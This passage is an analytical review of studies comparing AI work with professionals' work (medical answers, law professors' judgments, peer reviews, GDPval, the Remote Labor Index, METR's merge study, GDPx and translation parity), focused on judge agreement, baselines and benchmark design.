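The researchers did not measure agreement because they considered the rankings personal preferences, but that is a reason to measure it. If the preferences are purely personal, the 79% describes only the tastes of these 52 physicians. Measuring agreement would show whether they were responding to something in the answers that other physicians would see too. With 150 rankings spread over 20 or 30 questions, several physicians must have ranked the same answers, so the researchers had the data to check this. The physicians also knew from the invitation that the survey compared AI answers with doctors' answers, which gave them a reason to look for the difference.

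A survey about polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder that affects more than one woman in ten, used a better human text, taken from an organisation's published advice rather than one doctor's quick reply. Graca, Dallaway and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing ChatGPT vs. evidence-based online responses for polycystic ovary syndrome self-management*, took twelve questions and answers from AskPCOS, a website whose answers rest on national evidence-based guidelines and have been scientifically vetted. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered the same questions. Forty-three clinicians from fourteen countries saw both answers to each question, unlabelled, and scored each from 0 (harmful) to 4 (excellent, needing no clarification).

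ChatGPT scored significantly higher than the website on eleven of the twelve questions, and its average lead across all twelve was 0.82 points. The two scored about the same on the other question, whether a newly diagnosed woman has to try for a pregnancy right away. On what to do about feeling tired and worried, no clinician scored the website's answer higher. Easier language can't explain the lead, since ChatGPT's answers scored as slightly harder to read on standard readability formulas, though the difference wasn't significant.

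One result should make us cautious about what the scores mean. When the question was what can happen if the condition goes unmanaged, the website's guideline-based answer got a median score of 1, "inaccurate response", so at least half the clinicians rated vetted advice as inaccurate or worse. It seems more likely that many gave the answer a low accuracy score for being thin, or for its tone, than that they disagreed with the guidelines. Graca and colleagues warn that the ratings do not measure clinical correctness, and that some clinicians may have recognised ChatGPT from its style or length.

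Seventeen of the respondents worked in secondary care, nine worked in primary care, and thirteen practised traditional, complementary or integrative medicine, including nine acupuncturists. ChatGPT's lead did not differ significantly between these groups, but the groups were so small that the study could have detected only a large difference.

Agreement was poor, with weighted kappa ranging from −0.03 to 0.37 across the twelve questions. It was indistinguishable from chance for five questions, and the researchers class it as only fair for the other seven. But the paper describes the statistic inconsistently, both as agreement between the scores for ChatGPT's answer and the website's and as agreement between different clinicians. If it compares the two answers' scores, a low kappa may just mean that ChatGPT tended to score higher, which is already the main finding. Only agreement between clinicians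 would measure how reliable the scores are. On that reading, the forty-three professionals shared a general preference for ChatGPT but agreed on little else.

### Law professors judging their peers

The law study avoids several of these problems. Salinas and colleagues got their human answers from the same sixteen professors who later served as judges, so the answers used for comparison came from clearly qualified people. They told the models to keep to the length of typical professors' answers, and they collected enough overlapping verdicts to examine agreement among the judges directly.

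The AI answers won an average of 75.33% of their comparisons with professors' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 75.92%, and NotebookLM, which could consult the casebook, won 74.75%. All sixteen judges preferred the AI answers overall. Individual judges chose them at least 56% of the time, with a median of 76%.

The professors' own answers varied widely. The most successful professor won 51% of comparisons with the AI systems, and the least successful won 3%. When the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the choices, the best professor ranked second, behind Gemini and ahead of NotebookLM, and the gap with Gemini was not statistically significant. The title's claim that law professors prefer AI over peer answers therefore holds for the average peer but not for the best one, who did about as well as the AI systems. How much a student would have gained by asking Gemini instead would have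 depended on which professor they had.

Gemini won 77.17% of comparisons on questions about particular cases or statutes and 74.24% on hypotheticals, where a student needs to see a rule applied to new facts. This small gap suggests that Gemini didn't win mainly on memory, even though the professors wrote for about three minutes without looking anything up. Professors could flag their own answers if they didn't teach the topic or had needed to do research. They flagged 14 of 153, and dropping those answers left the results almost unchanged. Unfamiliar topics were therefore not the reason the professors lost, though haste may have been.

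Judges could also flag any answer, whether it won or lost its comparison, as poor enough to hinder a student's learning. On average, they flagged 3.53% of the AI answers and 12.06% of the professors' answers, and the 95% intervals are far apart. Rates again varied widely among professors, from 1.00% to 39.75%, and the professor with the lowest rate was flagged less often than either AI system. Each flag is one professor's opinion that an answer would mislead a student, and nobody observed a student being misled.

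It is uncertain how far these results extend to other professors. The researchers invited the sixty who had taught from the same casebook in the previous four years, and sixteen took part. Almost all the participants had tenure, and 38% taught at one of the fourteen top-ranked US law schools, compared with 22% of all sixty. If professors at highly ranked schools write better short answers, this sample made the comparison harder for the AI. But research reputation may have little to do with a talent for quick explanations.

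### Did the professors share a standard?

A high win rate could come from a shared professional standard, or from sixteen people who each happen to like the way AI writes. Salinas and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by taking the pairs of Gemini and professor answers that at least two judges had seen, and counting how often two judges of the same pair chose the same answer. Agreement averaged about 0.77 on policy questions, 0.68 on cases and statutes, and 0.65 on both doctrine and hypotheticals.

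They then compared these figures with the minimum agreement possible given the AI's win rate, |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of judges who chose the AI answer. For p = 0.75, the minimum is 50%. Agreement in every category was well above that minimum, and the researchers conclude that the professors were applying a shared but unstated standard.

A 50% baseline for agreement is too low. If two judges each choose the AI answer 75% of the time, 50% is the lowest agreement possible. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose the AI answer in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of cases and both choose the professor's in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance.

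| Type of question | Observed agreement | Above 62.5% by | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | about 0.77 | 14.5 points | 0.39 |
| Cases and statutes | about 0.68 | 5.5 points | 0.15 |
| Doctrine | about 0.65 | 2.5 points | 0.07 |
| Hypotheticals | about 0.65 | 2.5 points | 0.07 |

The agreement rate for cases and statutes looks a little better than it is, because Gemini won 77% of those comparisons, which raises chance agreement to about 65%. Policy questions are the only category where the professors agree much more than a shared preference for AI answers would predict. Each category has ten questions, so differences of two or three points could easily be noise.

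A worse problem is that the supplement's formulas calculate p separately for every pair of answers, from the same votes that produce the agreement figure. Suppose six judges compare two answers and split three to three. Of the fifteen possible pairs of judges, six agree, so observed agreement is 40%. The minimum, with p at one half, is zero, so the excess is 40 points. If all six judges choose the same answer, observed agreement and the minimum are both 100%, and the excess is zero. Calculated this way, agreement can never fall below the minimum, and for a given number of judges the excess is largest when they are most divided. The excess that Salinas and colleagues report is therefore no evidence of a shared standard.

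Their paper has better evidence of a common standard. For each judge, the researchers used only the other judges' votes to measure how strong the professors' answers were. Judges tended to choose a professor over the AI more often when their colleagues rated that professor highly, whether or not the judges themselves wrote winning answers. Professors with unrelated tastes would show no such pattern, so they share some standard, though the agreement figures suggest that it is a loose one outside policy questions. Oddly, agreement was highest on the questions least likely to have a right answer. If the professors had mostly been spotting legal errors, we would expect them to agree more about hypotheticals with a settled outcome.

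Judges who share a standard may simply share a liking for fuller answers, so the paper's test of style is important. The researchers scored every answer for length, readability, organisation, confident tone, references to legal authority, nuance in the reasoning, and features meant to support learning, such as guiding questions. They fitted a model that uses only the differences between the two answers' scores to predict which answer a judge will choose.

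Length was the strongest predictor. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 1.9 times the odds of winning, so it would win 65% of otherwise even contests. Answers that scored as easier to read or more supportive of learning won less often, and the remaining features made no significant difference. Salinas and colleagues then estimated how often the AI would have won if judges cared only about these features. It won more often than predicted, especially where its style gave it the poorest chance. They infer that content explains at least part of the AI's advantage.

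That is probably right, but the test can't establish it, because it assigns to "content" anything the seven scores miss. A program calculated the scores from words and sentence structure alone, so they miss grammar, polish and flow as well as whether the rule is correct. Someone typing for three minutes will leave mistakes and awkward phrasing that a language model won't, and judges may well notice. The test can also mistake content for style, as when a longer answer wins because it mentions an exception that the shorter one left out. A more direct test would give both answers the same style and check whether judges still prefer the same one.

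To include newer systems, the researchers replaced the professors with an automated judge, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick. They first checked its choices against the majority of the human judges. It agreed with the majority about as often as the professor who did so most, and more often than most of the others. It then compared 42,652 pairs of answers and ranked every AI system above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. This is weaker evidence than the professors' own choices, because the check covered only answers by professors and the two Google systems, and because a judge that matches professors' choices so closely may share any bias they have toward longer answers.

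### Reviews of academic papers

Peer reviewers usually work unpaid and in a hurry, so beating them could be no more meaningful than beating a Reddit volunteer. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tried to remove this objection by using unusually good human reviews. They work at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, whose rapidPeer service pays outside experts to review draft papers before journal submission. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Former editors of major journals told the researchers that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

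The researchers used all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026, along with their 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had only the anonymous manuscript and the guidelines that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers. In the other, it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web, which it did about twelve times per review. Human reviewers had the advantage of access to supplementary files. Claude may also have had an advantage, because its training data might include work that appeared after the paper, and the researchers tested for this.

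Most of the verdicts came from an automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which preferred the AI review overall in all 134 pairs. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company so that it would not be judging the work of a related model. Because AI systems can also prefer AI writing in general, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and had the judge compare them again. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage, both in this test and among reviews of similar length. The rewriting test is close to the direct test of style that the law study lacked, and it makes a simple preference for AI prose an unlikely explanation. It can't rule out that GPT-5.5 and Claude have similar standards for what a review should contain.

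The study's human evidence comes from three former editors of major journals, who compared ten randomly selected pairs of reviews without knowing that one in each pair came from an AI. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87%. If those judgments were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 70% to 95%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because all thirty come from three people judging the same ten pairs. Still, a result this lopsided would be very surprising if editors in general had no preference. The paper's headline range of 87 to 100% combines the editors' result on these ten pairs with one automated judge's result on the whole collection, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

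The editors and the automated judge used rapidPeer's criteria, under which a good review is comprehensive, constructive and useful for revising the paper. The service asks for at least a page and a half of suggestions and tells reviewers not to dwell on whether a paper suits a particular journal. These criteria suit a language model well because it can produce detailed suggestions on every section. An editor deciding what to publish may care more about whether a reviewer has spotted the one flaw that invalidates the paper, or can tell that its main idea is no longer new. Turner notes that King and Worthington do not claim to have tested these abilities, and calls the study a limited demonstration.

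Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, is harsher and calls the paper "provocative and expensive but overclaimed". The charge of overclaiming seems fair for the phrase "at their best". The human reviews were very good as a group, but almost every paper had only one, by whichever expert rapidPeer engaged, and the best of several experts might have done better. The choice of expert can matter a lot, since in the law study the average professor did far worse than the AI but the best one matched it. Researchers at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) found a similar result for peer review. In scientists' ratings, full reviews by GPT-5.2 matched or beat those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

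However, King and Worthington had no obvious wish to see the AI win. King told Times Higher Education (*AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*) that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does.

King and Worthington also cite two other comparisons from 2026, with conflicting results. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok studied 119 articles from the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points of substance than ChatGPT did. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context. Zancanaro and colleagues studied 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. Two editors who did not know which reviews came from an AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven quality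 criteria.

These results may not conflict. Rajakumar and colleagues examined the points the reviews raised, while the cardiology editors rated the reviews' quality. A well-organised review could score highly with an editor and still contain fewer points worth acting on. The studies also used different manuscripts, human reviewers and AI systems, any of which could explain the disagreement, and two editors at one journal are weak evidence for a general claim about quality. King and Worthington's result fits better with the cardiology study, but their AI reviewer was a recent model at its maximum reasoning setting, so it doesn't show that Rajakumar and colleagues were wrong about the ChatGPT reviews they examined.

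### The conditions these trials share

All these trials compared short pieces of writing, from a paragraph on contract law to a few pages of comments on a manuscript. The physicians and professors could not do other parts of their jobs, such as asking a patient a follow-up question or watching a student's face and trying a different explanation. Language models perform best when a single prompt contains everything the task requires.

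Most of the human authors also had little time or little reason to do their best. The Reddit physicians were volunteers, and the law professors were told to be quick. rapidPeer's reviewers are the clearest exception, since they were paid well and hoped for more work, and the AI beat them too. Low effort is therefore less convincing as a general explanation for the AI's wins, but it probably still explains part of the margin in the Reddit trials.

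Whether a hurried human answer is an unfair standard depends on what we want to know. A law student with a question after class would get about three minutes of the professor's attention, and many people who post on r/AskDocs have no better doctor to ask. For them, the trials compare the AI with the help they could realistically get otherwise. The trials are much weaker evidence about whether an AI can match a professional who has an afternoon to work on the problem.

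The judges also rated the text of the answers rather than the effects of using them. The professors said which answer they would give to a student, but no student took an exam after reading one. No patient followed the advice in the medical trials. King and Worthington state that they did not measure whether a paper improved more when it was revised using the AI's review than when it was revised using the human's.

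## Benchmarks that set AI work against professionals' work

Most office work produces a file that somebody else has to use, such as a price quote in Excel or a slide deck for a client, and a professional may spend a day making it. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval to compare AI systems with people on this kind of work. In one example task from Patwardhan and colleagues, the concierge of a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and a document full of screenshots into a branded PDF manual for booking members' accommodation.

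The "GDP" in GDPval stands for gross domestic product. The designers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose from each the mostly computer-based occupations with the largest total pay. The resulting 44 occupations include nurses, lawyers, film editors and private detectives. The designers then recruited experts with an average of 14 years' experience, accepting fewer than one in ten applicants, and these experts wrote 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work, which is the human answer.

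Experts judged only 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. A judge from the same occupation read the request and the files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained the ranking in writing. A judge new to a task took 109 minutes on average. With three attempts per task and three judges per attempt, scoring one model took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

### The first results

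Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with judges rating 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) described this figure correctly, and CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* also reported GPT‑5's 38.8% as wins and ties combined. The confusion over whether such figures include ties comes from OpenAI's own paper, which gives a nearly identical number for GPT‑5 but labels it a win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues also follow the 47.6% with a remark that models matched or beat the experts in just over half the tasks, although no model reached half in the published figures, even with ties.

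Scores depended heavily on the type of file. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 48% for PowerPoint files, 46% for PDFs and 45% for Excel files, but only 14% for plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, which took its figures from a chart in the paper. GPT‑5 scored 36% for Excel files and 22% for plain text.

The plain-text scores are surprising because professors in the law study preferred the AI's short plain answers about three times in four. But the law professors typed for three minutes, while GDPval's professionals spent hours, and careful human prose seems to be much harder to beat. Judges may also have rewarded attractive layout, which was Claude's strength, whereas GPT‑5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations,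 so the chart can't show how much the format itself mattered. To find out, a researcher would have to give judges the same content with and without the formatting.

Some of the losses had simple causes. More than half of GPT‑5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to convert its files to images and check them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five points. A client would be right to reject a report with this defect, but a loss for that reason is weak evidence of whether the model understood the accounting.

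The models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

### How bad the losing work was

A judge who prefers the professional's work may still think the AI's work is usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine a sample of GPT‑5's losing work, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would do real damage, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. About 26% were "bad", or unfit for use, and nearly half were "acceptable but subpar". In the other 23%, the experts reversed the verdict in GPT‑5's favour.

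GPT‑5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the sample was typical, roughly 18% of everything it submitted was unfit for use, including nearly 2% that was catastrophic. If we also assume that work which won or tied was usable, about 82% of its work was usable, although only 38.8% matched or beat the professional's. Which of these two figures matters more may depend on whether someone needs the best available work or adequate work quickly.

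The 2% is hard to interpret because no one graded the professionals' losing work on the same scale. Experienced people also send out reports with dangerous mistakes.

The time saved depends on these failures too. Axios passed on the finding that the leading models finish GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts do. That ignores the time it takes to find out whether the work is any good. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the time needed when an expert tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

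expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is the expert's time to review the work, H is the expert's time to do the task alone, and w is the share of the model's work that the expert can keep. For GPT‑5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, H was 404 minutes and w was 0.39. The total is 360 minutes, so the expert is 1.12 times as fast with GPT‑5 as without it, although GPT‑5 alone is 90 times as fast as the expert. GPT‑4o, with a w of 0.125, would have slowed the expert down.

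If w rose to 0.709, the win-or-tie rate of GPT‑5.2 Thinking, and the times stayed the same, the expert would be 1.75 times as fast. Even if w were 1, the expert would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because checking would still take 109 minutes. The formula probably understates the speedup by assuming that the expert redoes all the "acceptable but subpar" work from scratch, but it also overstates the benefit because it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the expert misses.

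### Shorter instructions

GDPval's requests are unusually complete, telling the worker where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the finished file should look like. Patwardhan and colleagues left out such details, cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, and gave the shortened versions to GPT‑5. Experts rated its work lower than its work on the full requests, and the researchers say the model struggled to work out the missing context.

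A manager's request is often closer to the short version, so the result suggests that GDPval scores overstate how well a model would do with ordinary instructions. It doesn't show that people would cope better, because no new professionals worked from the short requests.

### Later scores and successors

OpenAI reported 74.1% wins or ties for GPT‑5.2 Pro at the end of 2025, and later 84.9% for GPT‑5.5. Because these are rates of wins or ties, the comparisons still included the professionals' work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, list expert judgment as the scoring method for the GPT‑5.2 results, but note that OpenAI hasn't said how many judges it has used since the original paper.

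Newer models also have a small unfair advantage on the old tasks, because they can search the web. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that attempts it a year later can look up what happened, which the professional could not. Even if hindsight turned all those tasks from losses into wins, it would explain only about five points of the rise since GPT‑5, which is more than forty points.

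By September 2026 OpenAI no longer featured GDPval prominently. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page for that model, have no GDPval score. In November OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described an internal successor, GDPval v2, which uses longer workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported the same gains, without saying who judged the work or whether they compared it with a person's. The 6.2-point gain could be a rise in wins against professionals, in wins against another model or in the share of tasks passed. It is evidence that the new model is better than the old one, but it can't be added to the 84.9%.

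GDPval-AA is a separate project by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It uses OpenAI's public tasks but leaves out the human answers. When Brand and Burnham examined it in February 2026, another AI system, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the models' work in pairs. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* still ranks models by Elo ratings from blind paired comparisons, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, but the margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively level.

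A lead of 266 points means that Claude Opus 5.5 should beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in about 82% of comparisons. It doesn't show how often either would beat a professional, because no chain of comparisons connects the models to a person. The public release that Patwardhan and colleagues describe consists of requests and reference files, so outsiders would have to commission human answers, which may be why Artificial Analysis didn't include any.

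OpenAI also built an automated judge, based on GPT‑5, which compares a model's work with the professional's. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The gap is wider after correcting for the 50% agreement expected from coin-tossing, with scores of 0.31 for the judge and 0.42 for the experts. The judge agreed with experts less often when the work came from OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues suspect that it favours work from models like itself. They still recommend human experts for grading.

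### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, a month after GDPval appeared, the data company Scale AI and the research non-profit Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, another benchmark that compares AI with paid human work. Its tasks are projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features. Another wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specific instruments.

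The AI gets the client's brief and files. The organisers then ask three judges to decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The results were very different from GDPval's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Where they come from | Experts devised them for the benchmark | Freelancers had done them for clients |
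| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts in the AI's favour | The judge prefers its work or calls a tie | The judge finds its work at least as good |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Some explanations for the gap don't hold. Both scores count ties in the AI's favour, so how ties are counted doesn't explain it. Both benchmarks also supply all the information the task requires. The top scores came from different models, GPT‑5.2 Pro on GDPval and Claude Opus 4.6 on the Remote Labor Index, but Opus 4.6 wasn't weaker at office work. Brand and Burnham point out that it was well ahead of GPT‑5.2 on GDPval-AA at the time.

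The kind of work probably matters most. A language model can make a spreadsheet or a slide deck by writing code, but to make a convincing product animation it has to see what it has made and notice errors such as a hinge that bends the wrong way. Length matters too, since the average project takes four times as long as a GDPval task, and GDPval's own win rates fall as tasks get longer. More can also go wrong in a long project. Suppose the earbuds job has six parts, the client needs all of them, and an AI has a 60% chance of doing each one acceptably, independently of the others. The client would then accept less than 5% of the AI's attempts.

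The models also had limited tools. In one set-up, they worked on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run, so they used less capable substitutes. In another, they generated video with a separate Google model, so their videos had that model's faults, such as garbled text. Early tests allowed only an hour per project. The organisers later allowed much more time and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. Poor tools therefore can't explain most of the gap, though the models might have done somewhat better with the freelancers' own programs.

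The judge's point of view could also contribute. A GDPval judge compares two pieces of work as a colleague in a familiar field, while a Remote Labor Index judge imagines being the customer. Brand and Burnham reasonably complain that little is known about how either group decides, or what stops judges from relying on superficial features.

The 4% figure is for models from early 2026. The systems at the end of the year are much stronger, so it shouldn't be used as a current estimate. Neither percentage measures the share of jobs, or of work, that an AI could take over. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results a judge can see or hear, which excludes most remote work, and GDPval covers the tidier parts of 44 occupations. An AI could match most professionals on a one-day report and fail almost every freelance animation job in the same month.

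### Whether a maintainer would merge it

Anyone can propose a change, or patch, to an open-source project, and a maintainer decides whether it is good enough to merge. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used that decision to check SWE-bench Verified. In this popular test, AI systems try to fix 500 real software problems, and a program runs tests on the results.

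Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing who had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written for the same collection of problems and that the projects had merged. They accepted or rejected each patch separately instead of comparing AI and human patches in pairs. The control showed how often human work passes the same judges, which GDPval does not measure.

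The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. To avoid blaming the AI for every rejection of an AI patch, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 points lower on average than the models' scores on the automated tests. About half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests could not detect. GPT‑5's code was noticeably weaker in this last respect than the Claude models'.

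The adjustment is sensible but imprecise. With only 47 human patches, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the model with an adjusted score of 50% could have a true score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR acknowledges that its error bars omit this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they do accept some bad ones, the adjusted scores are too high. The control also has problems, since a maintainer might recognise an old patch or apply stricter standards than the project had when it merged the patch.

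METR warns against treating the study as an equal comparison of people and AI. Human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it, while the models got one attempt and no feedback. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only another round of revision. The rates are also out of date, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

FrontierCode, a later benchmark from the coding company Cognition, scores AI changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. OpenAI lists 53.3% for GPT‑6 Astra on the main part of version 1.1. METR's control suggests that human patches could score well below 100% on this benchmark, so their score would be a better comparison than 100%.

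### Missing context and GDPx

The most common objection to GDPval is that it gives the model everything it needs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, raised this objection in November 2026 when it released its own benchmark, GDPx. According to the business site Under30CEO, the firm considers GDPval impressive for its time but argues that gathering context is a large part of most real jobs. In GDPx's finance tasks, the AI works on a mock private equity deal for a snack company and has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files.

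Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT‑6 Astra at 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Safety filters lowered some scores by stopping models from attempting tasks in fields such as biology and security. When SemiAnalysis left out the three affected fields, GPT‑6 Astra came first.

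OpenAI's researchers list the point about context among GDPval's limitations, and their experiment with shorter requests supports it. However, the fall from 84.9% to 12% doesn't measure how much context matters, because the tasks, models and scoring also differ. GDPx reports the share of tasks a model passes, with up to eight hours for each, while GDPval reports the share of comparisons in which a model at least matches a person. A model that passes 12% of GDPx's finance tasks would be close to parity with a good junior associate who would pass 15% under the same time limit, but far from it if the associate would pass 90%. The pass rate can't show how the model compares with professionals until people attempt the same tasks under that limit.

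Tamindir reports that the tasks in GDPx came from fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. These firms know where models fail, so they are good at writing hard tasks, and they profit if AI companies conclude that their models need more data in those areas. GDPx therefore seems more likely to contain hard tasks than typical ones, though that is no reason to dismiss its results.

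### One human answer and judges who disagree

GDPval has a single human answer for each task, so a model can win because it did well or because that professional did worse than usual. Over 220 tasks, unusually good and bad human answers should roughly cancel out, but any advantage or disadvantage that all the professionals share will not.

One likely advantage for the human experts is that each task was developed together with its human answer. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) states that the tasks are based on existing work or on similar work made for the purpose. An expert who writes a request with a finished report in mind will tend to ask for what the report contains, while the model sees only the request and has to guess at anything the expert forgot to mention. Reviewers checked that another member of the occupation could complete each task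 from the context provided, which should have limited the problem, but they did not commission an answer from such a person.

A second set of human answers would help a great deal, because it would allow a human-against-human control to compare with the 84.9%. It would not be especially expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average labour cost at $361 per task and $86 per review, so a second answer to all 220 tasks would cost about $79,000, and three judges for each pair would add about $57,000. By the same estimates, judging a single model under the full design costs up to $170,000. These figures use median wages, which underestimate what such experienced people charge, but that affects both totals.

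SemiAnalysis also objects that GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. That is a fair objection to relying on one judge's verdict about one report, but a weaker objection to an average of nearly 2,000 verdicts, where disagreement mostly pulls the score toward 50%. However, the weakest models raised the 71% average, so agreement must have been lower for some of the models that mattered most.

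Pass-or-fail scoring, as in GDPx, doesn't remove the disagreement among professionals. Those who can't agree on which of two reports is better would probably also disagree about what a report must contain to pass. With a fixed test, one of them decides this in advance without the others' input.

### When most AI answers win

Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval as a benchmark with no upper limit because, if models overtake the professionals, OpenAI can replace the human answers with work by ever stronger models. Until it does, judges' errors keep the highest score a model can expect well below 100%. In the simple model of noise described earlier, an AI that was truly better on every task would still lose 18% of its comparisons, and GPT‑5.5 lost 15.1%. Judges probably make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is large, so some of those losses may be real, but the benchmark has little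 room left to distinguish a very good model from an even better one.

Ties make high scores harder to interpret. One GDPval task is to answer a question about a government savings plan by email. If two replies are both correct, clear and polite, neither can be much better than the other. Brand and Burnham prefer the win-or-tie rate because a model might tie on many such tasks however capable it became. But the win-or-tie rate also approaches its maximum sooner, so a model that just matches the professional on every simple email may score about the same as one that would beat any professional on a hard valuation.

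Replacing the human answers with a model's, as GDPval-AA does, leaves room to measure further progress but no longer directly shows how models compare with professionals. If a new model beats last year's in 60% of comparisons, a customer learns that it has improved but has to guess what that means for the choice between hiring a person and using the model. Researchers could in principle estimate how the new model compares with professionals through older models that were compared with both, but the estimate would become less reliable with each intermediate comparison.

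A benchmark can also use harder tasks, as OpenAI seems to have done with GDPval v2. Harder tasks give scores room to rise again only for as long as professionals can still produce work worth comparing with, and each hour added to a task makes both the human answer and the judging more expensive. A benchmark could also raise the human standard, for example by using the best of five professionals' attempts or by having a senior colleague correct the work before the judges see it. Many firms already have a senior colleague review important work before a client sees it. An AI that won 85% of comparisons against one person's unreviewed attempt might win far fewer against this higher standard.

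## Experiments that change the set-up of the comparison

A single study can't show how much of a win rate comes from the answers and how much from the design of the comparison. To find out, researchers have to keep the answers the same and change the design. The best evidence of this kind comes from machine translation, because in 2018 a team at Microsoft claimed parity with professional translators and then released its translations for others to test.

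### The parity claim in translation

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, hired bilingual crowd workers online to score English translations of Chinese news from 0 to 100. The workers saw single sentences in random order, with one translation at a time next to the Chinese. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and a professional human translation averaged 68.5. The team claimed parity because it had defined parity as no statistically significant difference.

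A worse test makes this kind of parity easier to reach, because careless judges miss real differences. The result also depended on which human translation was used. The system scored significantly higher than the English version that came with the test articles (62.1), and higher than a version people had made by correcting Google Translate's output (67.3).

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators whether the same system's output or the same human translation better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. On single sentences, the translators chose the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human version 41.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On whole articles, they chose the machine's version 37% of the time and the human version 52%. If each tie counts as half a win, the machine's score falls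 from 54% on sentences to 42.5% on articles.

The system translated each sentence separately, so it couldn't keep names consistent. One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". In the machine translation, the name appeared as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. Judges who see only one of these sentences have little reason to object.

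Other professionals read only the English and said which text was better English. They preferred the human version in both conditions, and chose the machine version less often for articles (22%) than for sentences (32%).

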